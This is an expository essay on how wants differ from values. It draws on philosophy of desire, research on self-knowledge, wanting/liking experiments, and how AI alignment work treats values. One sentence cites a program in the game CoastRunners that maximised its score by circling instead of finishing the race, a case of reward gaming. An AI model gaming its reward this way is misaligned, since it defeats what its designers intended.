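# The distinction between wants and values: self-knowledge, satisfaction, constancy, and what behaviour reveals

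## What wants and values are, and the three ways they are said to differ

A want is a desire to get or do something, usually one that a person feels now, such as thirst or the wish to see a particular film tonight. A value is something a person cares about as worthwhile, such as honesty or a friend, and it shows in how she judges, feels and acts over a long time. People distinguish the two in ordinary speech. Someone can admit without contradiction that she does not always live by her values, even though each time she failed to, she did something she in some sense wanted to do. Philosophers, psychologists and, more recently, people who build artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to say what the difference is.

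Mira, an invented person, wants lunch at noon on Tuesday. She has no doubt that she wants it. She eats, and when a colleague offers her a sandwich at two, she doesn't want it. By noon on Wednesday she is hungry again. Every Sunday she rings her sister, who is ill. She has never called this a value, and if a questionnaire asked for her values, she might list independence and a sense of humour and leave out her sister. She cares about her sister as much after each call as before it, and as much now as she did ten years ago.

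Lunch and the phone call differ in whether Mira can tell what is going on in her. A mental state has transparency if its holder can readily tell that she is in it, and Mira's hunger has plenty. Her attachment to her sister may have less. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), most human values are implicit: people rely on them in making decisions without being aware of it. (Philosophers also use "transparency" for a narrower claim, that a person can learn what she thinks or wants by considering the world instead of looking inward.)

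Wants and values also differ in how satisfaction affects them. Eating ends Mira's want for lunch for a few hours. Psychologists use the word satiation for this temporary drop in how much someone wants a thing after having it. Making the Sunday call doesn't weaken the value behind it in the same way.

Wants and values also differ in constancy. The want for lunch comes and goes within a day, while her care for her sister has lasted for years. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) sorts human preferences into layers in roughly this way, with immediate wants and urges in one layer and abstract values in another. However, it describes values as persisting across societies and cultures rather than through one person's life.

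The three contrasts come from separate literatures on self-knowledge, appetite and the measurement of values over time, and they need not classify a mental state the same way. A man might crave company all afternoon without noticing, and lose the craving when a friend drops by. His craving is like a value in that it is hard to detect, but like a want in that it ends when satisfied.

### Wants and their neighbours

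Several other words are close in meaning to "want". A preference is comparative, so Mira can prefer soup to salad without much wanting either. A goal is an outcome that she has adopted and works towards, usually with a point at which she has reached it. Her care for her sister can give her a goal, such as getting her sister to see a specialist by spring, and she will still care about her sister after the appointment, when that goal has ended. A need is something she does badly without, whether or not she wants it. She may need iron, for example, without craving spinach.

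*The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out tasks on websites, draws a practical distinction between preferences and values. It defines a preference as a constraint that belongs to one task and maps directly onto an action, such as picking the vegan option. A value has to be interpreted before anyone can act on it, because it can be followed in several ways. For example, universalism, which the study takes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's catalogue of basic human values, could lead a shopper to a local business, an eco-friendly product or one that will last longer.

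Desire is usually marked by action, feeling and attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) opens with the example of Nora, who desires tea. She will typically make herself a cup. If she can't, she will feel the urge to, find the thought of tea pleasant and its absence unpleasant, and notice her mind going back to it. Tea will also seem to her a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these makes her state a desire. The most widely held theory defines desire by action: to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The disposition is enough, since a woman who craves a mango but won't go out to the shop for one still desires it.

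The action theory, however, seems to count too many states as desires. The philosopher Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and whose nerves then incline her to serve that way, though she has no desire to double-fault. Other theories therefore base desire on pleasure or attention. T. M. Scanlon, for example, proposed that the thought of a desired thing keeps occurring to a person in a favourable light. Holistic theories count a state as a desire if it has enough of these features, without requiring any particular one.

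Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, instead distinguishes two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get, for whatever reason. In a more robust sense, she wants only what genuinely attracts her. Mira wants to go to the dentist on Monday only in the behavioural sense, since she books the appointment and turns up but nothing about it attracts her. The ambiguity matters to anyone observing her, because a dentist appointment looks just like a concert in her diary.

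Desires can also be occurrent or standing. An occurrent desire is active in the mind now, like Nora's as she fills the kettle. A standing desire is one that a person has even while it plays no part in her thoughts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ben may want new skates for two or three months before he buys any, though he isn't thinking about skates for most of that time. Some philosophers deny that standing desires are real desires and treat them as mere dispositions to produce occurrent ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that standing desires help explain what happens. For example, Nora notices a new tin on her boyfriend's kitchen counter because she has a standing desire to know what tea is available to her.

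A want can be a standing desire, as Ben's wish for skates is, so the distinction between wants and values doesn't match the one between occurrent and standing desires. An occurrent desire can also be unconscious. A person may clumsily break her inkstand because she wants a new one, without knowing that she wants it, and by the encyclopedia's classification that desire is occurrent when she breaks it.

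### What valuing involves

Valuing something takes more than judging it to be good. Zhang, in *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand*, describes a music lover who judges death metal to be good, perhaps after a college course, but doesn't value it. She goes to several concerts and decides that the headaches are not worth it.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has given a fuller account, which Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, sets out in order to dispute one part of it. To value a thing for its own sake, on Scheffler's account, a person must meet four conditions:

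1. She believes that the thing is good, valuable or worthy.
2. She is susceptible to a range of emotions about it, which vary with the context.
3. She is disposed to experience those emotions as merited or appropriate.
4. She is disposed to treat certain considerations about it as reasons for action when she deliberates.

Someone who values going to the opera believes it is worthwhile, feels ecstasy at the end of *Götterdämmerung* and disappointment when bad weather cancels a performance, finds that disappointment fitting, and gives opera some priority in making plans. Kubala would drop the belief that opera is worthwhile and keep the other three conditions. On either account, valuing is a cluster of dispositions rather than a single feeling, and a person can have those dispositions while not thinking about opera.

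Agnieszka Jaworska's theory of caring, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, is a closer fit for a value whose object is a person. On this theory, to care about someone is to be motivated to act for her welfare for its own sake, to be disposed to feel good at the prospect of her doing well and bad at the prospect of her doing poorly, to pay attention to how she is doing, and to have the related emotions, such as fear when she is in danger and relief when the danger passes. Mira cares in this sense, although she has never named it.

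Her Sunday wish to pick up the phone is an occurrent want. Ringing her sister is part of what caring about her consists in, and not only a means to something else, as walking to the canteen is a means to lunch. Philosophers call a desire a "realizer desire" when its object would count as an instance of something the person wants for its own sake. The same call can therefore illustrate both a want and a value, which is one reason examples of one so often turn into examples of the other.

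Zhang uses three people eating ice cream sandwiches to ask how settled the cluster must be. All three judge the sandwiches good for the same reasons. Peta is eating hers to win a bet and would rarely buy one otherwise. Peter comes every Sunday, wants the sandwich for the same reasons that he thinks it good, and would be upset if his health made him stop. Petra studies the art and culture of desserts, and her interest is part of who she is. Zhang calls Peta's attitude one-off valuing but doubts that it is valuing, since many philosophers require a stable state of motivation. Adopting that requirement makes part of the constancy contrast true by definition, because a value must then outlast a single occasion, and psychologists can measure only how long it lasts.

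The parts of the cluster can also conflict. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius told the University of Minnesota Alumni Association that in the best case of valuing, a person's desires, emotions and judgments are in harmony; someone who values her marriage, for instance, wants it to continue. Mira lacks this harmony on a tired Sunday, when she thinks she ought to ring but rather wishes she didn't have to. Whether the whole cluster is a kind of desire is a separate dispute. David Lewis thought it was, and identified valuing with desiring to desire.

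### One word, several uses

Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value, use the word "values" in ways that would classify the events of Mira's week quite differently. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers on value alignment and found that definitions of the term were diverse, often shallow, and sometimes missing.

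Some usages are very broad. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* defines values as systematic preferences, moral or otherwise. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth (2025) goes further and ties a person's values to whatever feels "yummy" when she imagines it. His own list includes a mathematical theory of the insides of minds, a great night of dancing and favourite dishes at particular restaurants. Mira's lunch could easily qualify, though her phone call might not. One reader replied that helping sick friends was a considered value of his, even though the thought of doing a sick friend's grocery shopping mostly annoyed him, and that denying it was a value for that reason would be a nonstandard use of the word. Another reader thought Wentworth's description was closer to what people ordinarily call desires.

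Byrnes (2023), in *Valence & Normativity*, takes nearly the opposite view, that the way to find out people's values is to ask them and write down what they say. Their answers will tend to be socially approved and may have little influence on what they do, in which case their desires differ from their values. As a check, Byrnes says that someone who claims to value being a good friend but is a bad one should feel bad about it, deny it, avoid the question, or have an excuse ready. Someone who does none of these was lying or confused about their values.

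Whether the transparency contrast holds depends partly on which usage we choose. If values are what people report when asked, people know most of their values almost by definition. On Wentworth's usage, people can't easily identify their values by introspection, and may discover in hindsight that something they thought they valued a lot mattered to them only a little. So two writers could agree on every fact about Mira and still disagree about whether she knows her values.

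Another convention in alignment writing is to use "value" as a variable for whatever the speaker wants, or ought to want, from the long-run future of intelligent life, whether that is human flourishing, fun or what people would choose if they knew more and had thought longer. A technical field can reasonably use the word this way to refer to a goal that people still disagree about, but this sense has little to do with Mira's state of mind on Sunday afternoon.

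### What a machine might follow

The choice between following wants and following values determines what an AI system does. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI could follow, and an assistant running Mira's calendar would behave differently under each.

The assistant could follow Mira's **instructions**. If she says "no calls on Sunday", thinking of her employer, it blocks her sister's calls too. Gabriel warns against such literalism with the examples of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, and a program that learned to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners by going in circles without finishing the race.

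It could follow her **expressed intentions** by working out what she meant, which would fix the Sunday mistake. But people can intend things that are irrational, misinformed or harmful, and a fast system will meet situations its user has formed no intentions about.

The assistant could follow Mira's **revealed preferences**, meaning what her behaviour suggests she prefers. It would need only a record of what she does, not instructions. Gabriel objects that people choose things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction or because they heavily discount the future. He adds that some of their preferences are about how other people should live, and that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want little. Behaviour is also a poor guide to situations that seldom arise, so what Mira does on ordinary Sundays won't show what she would want done if her sister collapsed.

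The assistant could follow her **informed preferences**, which are what she would want if she were rational and informed. It would then have to correct the record of what she wants instead of just reading it, and someone would have to decide how to correct it. Even with full information, she might still have cruel or self-destructive aims.

It could serve her interest or well-being, meaning what is objectively best for her, including health, security and social relationships. Yet a thing can be in Mira's interest without her being entitled to it, as in Gabriel's example of stealing.

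Or it could follow **values**, and do what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this. By values Gabriel means, roughly, facts about what is good or bad and what ought to be promoted, so the word refers to what is worth caring about rather than to Mira's psychology. He concedes that in practice a machine would have to work from people's beliefs about value, which leaves open whose beliefs it would use and who would choose them. He still prefers an approach that starts from principles, because principles can combine the other targets and let people direct the system within limits that protect others.

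Developers have mostly used preferences in place of values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises them for this, and for assuming with little discussion that an agent's values or goals can be inferred from its behaviour. The technical version of that assumption relies on a reward function, which gives each state or action a number for how good it is to the agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives these numbers as it acts and learns by trial and error to maximise their total over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour and estimates a reward function that would account for it.

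Given Mira's week, such a program might assign a high number to eating when hungry, a low one to eating again at two, and another high one to ringing her sister. These numbers are all on the same scale, and the method alone doesn't distinguish a passing want from a lasting care. The record also fits more than one explanation. Mira may ring because she loves her sister, because she promised their mother, or because a silent Sunday makes her uneasy, and she would call at the same hour in each case.

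Training from people's stated judgments can lose the same information. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers supply the reward. Annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, considered whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless. The training reduced their feedback to a single reward signal, counting deep moral commitments and surface preferences alike.

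## How people know what they want

If Mira says at noon that she wants lunch, it would sound like a joke to ask her, "How do you know you want it?" The philosopher Zeno Vendler thought such a question as silly as asking a person how he knows that he is in pain. We usually ask people how they know something when they might have got it wrong or had to find it out, and Mira doesn't seem to have found anything out. Byrne, in *Knowing What I Want*, thinks that philosophers who study knowledge have neglected the question and that it does have an answer.

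In one of Byrne's examples, Jim sits in his office cubicle wanting a cup of tea. He believes that his officemate Pam wants a coffee, because she normally has one at this time and is heading for the kitchen. But she has already had her coffee and now wants a chocolate biscuit. Jim is much less likely to be wrong about his own wish for tea, and Byrne calls this "privileged access". Jim can also find out what he wants without watching his own behaviour, a method he can't use on Pam. Byrne calls this "peculiar access". Peculiar access doesn't guarantee privileged access, since a person can have a special way of telling what mood she is in and still be a poor judge of whether she is depressed.

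Jim has authority about whether he wants tea because he drinks it when it comes and is visibly satisfied, so people who take his word for it aren't doing so out of politeness. His authority is weaker on larger matters, and his friends might reasonably doubt whether he really wants to run the company or stay single forever.

### From beliefs to wants

Most recent accounts start from a remark by the philosopher Gareth Evans about belief. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about the state of the world, just as you would if asked whether there will be one. Learning about one's mind by considering the world in this way is transparency in the narrower sense. Byrne turns it into a rule: if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*. The rule can hardly fail, because anyone who reasons from a premise already believes it, even if it is false. Byrne calls such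 a rule self-verifying. It looks like bad reasoning because the same inference doesn't work for other people. For example, the fact that the Philadelphia Phillies were originally known as the Quakers is no reason to conclude that Pam believes it.

Wants are harder to explain than beliefs, because wanting something to be so is quite different from thinking it is so. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argued that no question about the world could stand in for "What do you want to do?", and partly for that reason they rejected Evans's approach as a general theory. Byrne thinks one method ought to serve for all mental states. If people detected their sensations with a separate inner scanner, the scanner could break down by itself. Someone might then learn of an itch in her shin only by noticing that she was scratching it, which doesn't seem to happen to anyone.

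His own proposal begins with dinner. A companion offers him a choice between a sushi bar on the far side of town and an Indian restaurant just over the road, and asks which he wants. He considers the food, the cool decor of one and the garish decor of the other, and the bother of crossing town. Hardly any of this concerns his own mind. He concludes that the Indian restaurant is the best option and replies that he wants to go there. That suggests a first rule:

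> If doing something is the best option, believe that you want to do it.

Two variations on the dinner example show where the rule fails. Suppose he would also be delighted to eat sushi. He can easily know that he wants to, but the rule misses this want because sushi is only his second-best option. Now suppose instead that he dislikes both cuisines and doesn't much like his companion, who will take offence and refuse to publish his poetry if he cancels. He goes to the Indian restaurant because it is the best of his bad options. During the meal he thinks that he really doesn't want to be doing this, although by the rule he should have believed that he did.

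Some philosophers would say that he must have wanted to go, since he went on purpose, and in Heathwood's behavioural sense of "want" he did. Byrne sets this aside, because he is trying to explain what ordinary people know about themselves, and an ordinary person in that restaurant would deny wanting to be there. He repairs the rule by changing one word:

> If doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it.

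"Desirable" here has a dictionary sense of having qualities that cause a thing to be desired, such as being pleasant or excellent. The new rule gives the right answer in both cases, because the sushi is desirable but not best, and the evening with the bore is best but not desirable.

Byrne argues that people can judge whether something is desirable without first knowing whether they want it. When he wonders whether to join a discussion in the department lounge, he asks himself whether the others would applaud his remarks or whether he might commit some terrible fallacy, not whether he wants to join in. He uses this example to answer a critic who suspects that "desirable" simply means "desired", in which case a person would have to know what she wants before she could use the rule.

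### The bike ride

The repaired rule can fail. Byrne imagines lying on the sofa in misery on a sunny day. He knows that a bike ride by the river is desirable and that the exercise and scenery would cheer him up. Yet he doesn't want to go, and he has no stronger wish to stay on the sofa, because he doesn't care either way.

This is why Byrne calls the rule only "practically self-verifying". People mostly want what they think is desirable, so someone who follows the rule will mostly be right. The man on the sofa isn't wrong about himself either, because he doesn't apply the rule and knows that he doesn't want to cycle. Byrne therefore has to explain what stops him from applying it.

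Byrne argues that a person won't conclude that she wants to do something if she believes three things: that she intends to do something else, that she can't do both, and that what she intends is neither desirable nor the better option overall. The man on the sofa meets all three conditions, and nothing would keep him from cycling if he wanted to. Expecting not to go isn't enough to explain why he doesn't conclude that he wants to, because he could want to read a certain book this evening and know that he won't, having left it elsewhere. Intending to do something else isn't enough either, because a man who has settled on curry can still know that he wanted sushi.

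In *Deep, dark…or transparent?*, Ashwell (2012) changes the sofa example so that staying put has something desirable about it, since it is cosy and takes no effort. Byrne's conditions no longer hold, yet the person may still know that she doesn't want to exercise. The problem isn't specific to laziness. Ashwell judges that having children in a supportive, loving home would be valuable, but she finds in herself no desire to have any and doesn't consider the childless life she intends to lead undesirable.

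She also thinks Byrne has the order wrong. A person with no reason to stay on the sofa and a good reason to get up can explain her intention to stay only by saying that she doesn't want to go. So she must know what she wants before she knows what she intends.

### Valuing without wanting, and wanting without valuing

The sofa is one of a larger group of cases. In an earlier conference paper, *Knowing Our Desires*, Ashwell sets out two problems for the view that people learn what they want from their judgments of value. People can judge something valuable and know that they don't want it, as when a dentist convinces someone that flossing is good for her but she still doesn't want to floss. They can also want something that they don't judge valuable, such as another drink when they have had enough.

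A drinker may want another glass while thinking it a bad idea. One way to account for this is to require only a weaker judgment, that there is something to be said for the drink. But there is also something to be said for many things people don't want. Burning the family photographs would keep Ashwell warm on a winter's night, and she knows she doesn't want to burn them.

Byrne's best reply, from a later book, instead makes the judgment more demanding. He says that a single unappealing feature of cycling, such as that it will be tiring, can outweigh all its real attractions. In that case, the person on the comfortable sofa doesn't judge cycling desirable overall, and the rule gives no wrong answer. Roche (2023), in *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, defends a similar view but points out that the reply doesn't cover someone who has taken the tiredness into account and still judges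 cycling desirable, all things considered. Roche answers that such a person may know in some other way that she doesn't want to cycle, for instance by noticing how she feels and what she is doing.

The stricter judgment brings back the problem with the drink. Roche's example is Sinclair, who has decided that he urgently needs to give up smoking, but who keeps checking his watch before his break, pictures a cigarette, and says he would love a cigarette when he means to say "coffee". He doesn't judge a cigarette desirable all things considered. Roche suggests that he may have an urge instead of a desire, or that he infers his desire from these signs. Both are possible, but either way the rule doesn't cover a very ordinary sort of want. The rule therefore misses some wants if "desirable" is read strictly, and attributes wants people don't have if it is read loosely. Conlan, Merlo and Wright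 (2020), in *Eyes directed outward*, object that Byrne concedes his sense of "desirable" is easy to miss, whereas hardly anyone misunderstands the question "Do I want to?" It would be odd if people answered that question by way of one that is easier to get wrong.

According to Jordi Fernández, people learn what they want in two ways. A judgment that something is valuable can directly cause the belief that one wants it, without any inference. Bodily wants come with an urge, which he describes as finding it unpleasant not to be in some state. A thirsty man believes that he wants to quench his thirst because he feels the urge to. This second way explains how people know about wants they don't approve of, but it means the thirsty man learns about his mind from a feeling rather than by looking at the world. Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, adds that people can say what they want much more easily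 than they can describe the sensations that go with it, and that nobody could tell from raw sensation alone that she wanted apple juice rather than pear juice.

Ashwell suggests that people tell what they want by how valuable a thing looks to them, which can differ from how valuable they judge it to be. She compares this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines look unequal even to someone who knows they are the same length. Another glass of wine can look good to someone who knows she shouldn't have it, and flossing can look to be of little value to someone who accepts that she should do it. This suggestion handles the awkward cases well, but Ashwell admits that it has a drawback. It requires a capacity to see things as valuable, and probably a causal link from wanting a thing to seeing it that way, whereas one of the main attractions of Byrne's approach was that it avoided any special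 mechanism for self-knowledge.

### Feeling drawn to a prospect

Marcus ties knowledge of a want to pleasure rather than to looking outward. He means wants aimed at one's own enjoyment, whether the choice is between desserts or careers. Suppose Issa asks her roommate Rudy what she, Issa, wants to eat. Rudy says ice cream, because whenever Issa asks this, she is glad if she eats ice cream and regrets eating anything else. Issa believes Rudy and gets the ice cream. She may now know that she wants it, but she is acting on Rudy's advice about what will please her. On another night she wakes up craving ice cream, tosses and turns, and goes to the freezer. Marcus thinks Issa knows her want from the inside only in the second case.

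According to his account, to want ice cream in this way is to take pleasure in the thought of eating it. This pleasure is specifically about ice cream, and is a faint version of the pleasure she expects from eating it. Because this pleasure is the wanting, she doesn't have to infer what she wants from how she feels.

Marcus concludes that people can be wrong about what they want, though an account like this might seem to make them infallible. A man might pursue marriage to a film star and realise later that he had wanted to marry the girl next door all along. For Marcus, someone knows what she wants only if the thing gives her the pleasure she anticipated, so she can be wrong until she has it. He thinks such mistakes are common, and they needn't involve repression or self-deception. Someone may just have too little experience to imagine well how a thing will affect her. By contrast, only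 a very strange story could explain how someone was sincerely wrong about whether she believed that her eyes were hazel.

This seems too strict for many ordinary wants. Someone who orders a dish and dislikes it can say "I wanted it, and it was a mistake" as naturally as "I thought I wanted it." The first implies that she knew what she wanted but was wrong about what she would like. Marcus recognises both ways of speaking but argues that the second is more basic.

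Not all wants involve pleasure. Marcus measures bacon with a ruler so that his children get equal shares, and he can tell that he wants to divide it evenly from his judgment that this is fair. Something close to Byrne's method works here. Mira may know in the same way that she wants to go to the dentist, but she knows that she wants to go to a concert because the thought of it attracts her.

Peterson's *A Puzzle about Desire* (2017) also relies on attraction. If desires are dispositions, as the action theory holds, a person who knows her desire must know what she would do in various circumstances. To know that, she seems to need evidence about her past behaviour, which other people could use too. Yet a man who runs out of water while walking for help in the Nevada desert doesn't need to study his habits to know that he wants a drink. Peterson concludes that some desires are not dispositions,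 and that people know them by a distinctive feeling of attraction. If he is right, a want is easiest to know while it is active, since a standing want, such as Ben's two-month wish for skates, leaves less to feel at most moments.

Quassim Cassam goes further and holds that people know even mundane wants by inference from evidence about themselves.

### Wanting as lacking

Hunter, in *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, denies that a want is a state of mind, which all these accounts accept. He holds that to want something is to lack something that one needs, and that what a thing needs depends on what it takes to be a good thing of its kind. On this view, a geranium wants water and a rusty gear wants oil in the same sense that a person wants food. He was inspired by an old use of the English word "want", which survives when people say that a house is "in want of repair".

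It follows that people often don't know what they want. Someone short of protein wants protein even if she doesn't know it, and she may need a doctor to tell her. People can also believe they want something when they don't. Hunter describes Sarah carrying a new computer to the shop counter because she thinks hers has broken, unaware that her wife has already bought her another. Sarah needs a computer but doesn't lack one, so by this account she only thinks she wants one. Her false belief is enough to explain why she went to the shop.

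Most people would say that Sarah did want a computer, and that she stopped when she heard about the present. Hunter uses "want" for what writers on this subject usually call an unmet need, and he has some sympathy with the reply that he is describing only one use of the word. He also grants that people can't ordinarily crave something, long for it or prefer it without knowing that they do, and these are the states people mean when they say that wants are obvious. His account is still a useful warning, because "She doesn't know what she wants" sometimes means that she doesn't know what would do her good.

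### What evaluation contributes

If Byrne or Ashwell is roughly right, people know many of their wants by evaluating things. Mira knows that she wants the soup because it looks good to her. The evaluation needn't be correct. Roche imagines a man who wrongly judges that an end to sexism in hiring would be undesirable. His judgment still matches what he wants, so he can learn what he wants from it. Evaluations adopted from other people are more likely to mislead. People who have adopted their parents' or their profession's view of which careers are desirable could sincerely report wanting a career they don't actually want.

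A person's values affect what looks desirable to her, which complicates the contrast between obvious wants and hidden values. Roche wants to watch the television series *Severance* tonight and judges that it would be good to do so, and he traces both the want and the judgment to his interest in the philosophy of personal identity. Mira's Sunday call to her sister may be similar. She knows she wants to make the call because it looks worth making, and it looks that way because she cares about her sister. She can therefore discover what she wants through that care without noticing the care itself.

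### "Wanting", "liking" and the unseen faces

Evidence from neuroscience also challenges these accounts. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish two processes that usually occur together, which they call "wanting" and "liking". "Wanting" is the pull of a reward or a cue for it, such as the smell of food that sets an animal moving. "Liking" is the pleasure reaction to the reward itself. Researchers can gauge it in rats from facial movements, such as licking the lips at a sweet taste. Rats that have lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain will starve beside a full dish unless someone feeds them, but they react to sugar on the tongue as other rats do. Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus can make rats eat far more without showing any more signs of enjoyment.

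Ashwell saw that this was a problem for her own suggestion. How good a thing looks seems a better guide to whether a person likes it than to whether she feels moved to get it. If liking and motivation can separate, someone might find a thing as attractive as ever and know that she has no motivation to pursue it. Ashwell concluded in that paper that we have to keep "one eye on ourselves" as well as looking at the thing we want. The separation is also awkward for Marcus, because his account wouldn't count a "wanting" that grows without any expected or actual pleasure as the relevant kind of want.

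In *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior and Judgments of Value* (2005), Piotr Winkielman, Berridge and Julia Wilbarger tested whether such a pull could change without people feeling any different. Participants, some thirsty and some not, classified faces on a screen as male or female. Each face they could see was neutral, but just before it a happy, neutral or angry face appeared for about a sixtieth of a second, too briefly to notice. Afterwards they poured themselves a fruit drink, drank as much as they liked, and also rated their mood.

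Thirsty people poured and drank more after the hidden happy faces than after the angry ones. The faces had no such effect on people who weren't thirsty, and neither group reported a change in mood. In a second experiment, participants took only a sip and then judged the drink. Thirsty people valued it more after happy faces, again without reporting any change in how they felt.

The thirsty participants presumably knew that they wanted a drink, so the experiment doesn't cast doubt on the most basic kind of self-knowledge. But they didn't know that something had strengthened or weakened the want, or what had done it. (Choice blindness experiments, in which people defend choices they never made, raise a similar doubt about whether people know their reasons.) The second experiment also fits Byrne and Ashwell rather well, since the drink's apparent value changed in the same direction as the amount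 people drank. A thirsty person who asked herself how good the drink looked would have got an answer that matched her behaviour, though she would have thought the drink itself was the reason.

It is unclear how strong this evidence is. A mood scale measures how someone feels in general, and could easily miss brief pleasure at the sight of the jug, which is the feeling that matters to Marcus and Peterson. The samples were small, and several well-known priming effects from the same period failed to replicate when other researchers tested more people. In 2018, Winkielman and Yekaterina Gogolushko again found that emotional pictures shifted how much people drank, while emotional words did not have the same effect. That provides some support, but it comes partly from the same laboratory.

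## How someone can hold a value without knowing it

Quassim Cassam's essay *What Do You Really Want?*, written for The Philosophers' Magazine, starts with a waiter asking what you would like to drink. You may easily know that you want a gin and tonic, and Cassam calls such knowledge "mundane". He contrasts it with "substantial" self-knowledge, which covers your character, values, complex emotions and fundamental desires. Substantial self-knowledge takes effort. The wish to think well of yourself can get in its way, and other people can reasonably doubt your conclusions.

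Cassam's division doesn't quite match the one between wants and values, because he classes knowledge of fundamental desires as substantial. A desire for another child, for example, can be as hard to detect as any value.

### Katherine's question

In Krista Lawlor's *Knowing What One Wants* (2009), Katherine, a young mother, is watching her son sleep when she hears the words "have another" in her head. She can't tell whether this is an answer, a question or something else. From then on she notices her reactions. While putting away clothes that her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. When an acquaintance announces a pregnancy, she feels something that could be envy. She tries saying to herself that she wants another child, to see whether it seems true.

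In one version of the story, Katherine realises that the children she imagines are all just like the son she already has, and she concludes that she really wants to have him all over again. Her memories and pang of envy fit both this desire and a desire for another child, so she has to look at them more closely to tell which one she has.

Lawlor calls such reactions "internal promptings". Katherine asks why she keeps having them, and infers the desire that would best explain them. If she followed Byrne's rule, she would instead ask whether another child would be a good idea. In the best case, she feels at ease with her answer, the envy stops, and she begins to wonder how to have another child instead of whether she wants one. Lawlor warns that none of this proves Katherine right, because some people find uncertainty so uncomfortable that they cling to the first answer they reach and try to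 live by it.

Lawlor thinks wants lie on a spectrum from clear ones, such as wanting to get over the flu or have something cool to drink, to unclear ones, such as whether one wants one's mother-in-law to move in. Small matters can also be unclear, such as whether one wants to buy a particular pair of shoes or go for a run.

### From promptings to values

Cassam applies the same idea to values in *Knowing Yourself*, a chapter of his book *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014). The British politician Tony Benn asked in an early diary, "Am I a socialist?" Cassam reads this as a question about Benn's values as well as his beliefs. To answer it, Benn would have to consider what he cared about and how he was inclined to explain political events, and have some idea of what being a socialist involves.

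A person's behaviour alone may not settle what he values. Friedrich Engels drank heavily and lived very well, but it would be hard to argue that he wasn't a socialist. Conversely, a man might treat people of every race impeccably but feel moral solidarity only with his own. He could go over everything he has ever done and find no sign of this.

Another of Cassam's characters, Woody, shows how a person can have all the evidence and still not know what he values. Woody feels dismay and irritation when he pictures his teenagers' bedrooms and when he remembers that he left work without tidying his desk. He is conscious of each reaction, but he has to put them together to learn that he cares about order, and he needs a further step to learn that he is fastidious. He may never take that step if he lacks the concept or if the question never occurs to him. Likewise, Mira may notice that she wants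 to ring her sister on Sunday and that a late-night call frightens her, without ever concluding anything about what she values.

Sometimes the decisive evidence hasn't arrived yet. In Proust's novel, Marcel examines his feelings carefully and concludes that he no longer loves Albertine. Then he hears that she has left, and he is in anguish. On Cassam's reading, the anguish gave Marcel evidence of a love that was there all along, which he had lacked because he had never lost her before. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks instead that the suffering is part of what makes it love, and that Marcel didn't love Albertine while he was denying it. If she is right, he had no love to be ignorant of. Cassam answers that people can love someone while denying it, just as they can be jealous or depressed while denying it. He also points out that anguish needs interpreting, since a man might feel it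 at losing someone he depended on but didn't love.

### A difference of degree

Cassam thinks the drinker in the restaurant makes an inference too. She pictures a gin and tonic, imagines the taste or remembers last night's, and concludes from how these thoughts affect her that she wants one. The inference is so quick that she barely notices it. So for Cassam the two kinds of self-knowledge differ in degree. He also accepts that someone can think she wants a gin and tonic and realise when the glass arrives that she was wrong.

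In a review of *Self-Knowledge for Humans*, Carruthers (2015) agrees that all self-knowledge rests on evidence, and concludes that there is no principled distinction between the two kinds. Cassam resists that conclusion in his chapter, arguing that even if people infer both their values and their wish for a drink, inferring a value usually takes more work and meets more obstacles. This seems right, and a difference in degree can still be large, but it no longer separates wants from values. Cassam doubts that a parent has to work out that she loves her child, whereas Katherine has to work out a want. A state seems to be hard to detect when the evidence for it is scattered over months or years, or when something else could explain that evidence. This is true of values more often than of wants, and that is about all Cassam's account preserves of the transparency contrast.

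The contrast might be sharper if people know some of their mental states without inference. In *The "crux" of internal promptings*, Pedrini doubts that inference can explain how people know about internal promptings such as envy. If Katherine infers her desire from her envy, she must already know about the envy. If she also needs evidence for the envy, and evidence for that evidence, it is hard to see where she could begin. If she knows about some feelings directly, she may know about thirst directly too, and then knowing that one is thirsty would differ in kind from knowing that one is a socialist.

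### Treating feelings as evidence

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, propose a more specific mechanism, in which people have a best guess at what they value and revise it as evidence comes in. They infer this from ordinary remarks, such as someone saying that he thought he wanted something until he tried it, or that he pursued a career for years before deciding he had been following a social script. People who say such things are describing beliefs they once held about their own values.

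They suggest that the evidence about a person's values is reward, meaning the good and bad signals the body produces, such as pleasure at a taste. A reward isn't itself a value, just as a thermometer reading isn't itself a fever.

Their example is a man who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys the taste, and comes to believe they are good. Someone tells him they are ant larvae. He pictures himself eating squirming larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers his estimate of how good they are. Someone else tells him they are very healthy. He feels nothing in particular about this, but he already believes he values health, so he raises his estimate again. Later he reflects that he is automatically averse to putting insects in his mouth. This aversion would explain his disgust whatever he valued, so he partly reverses the earlier reduction.

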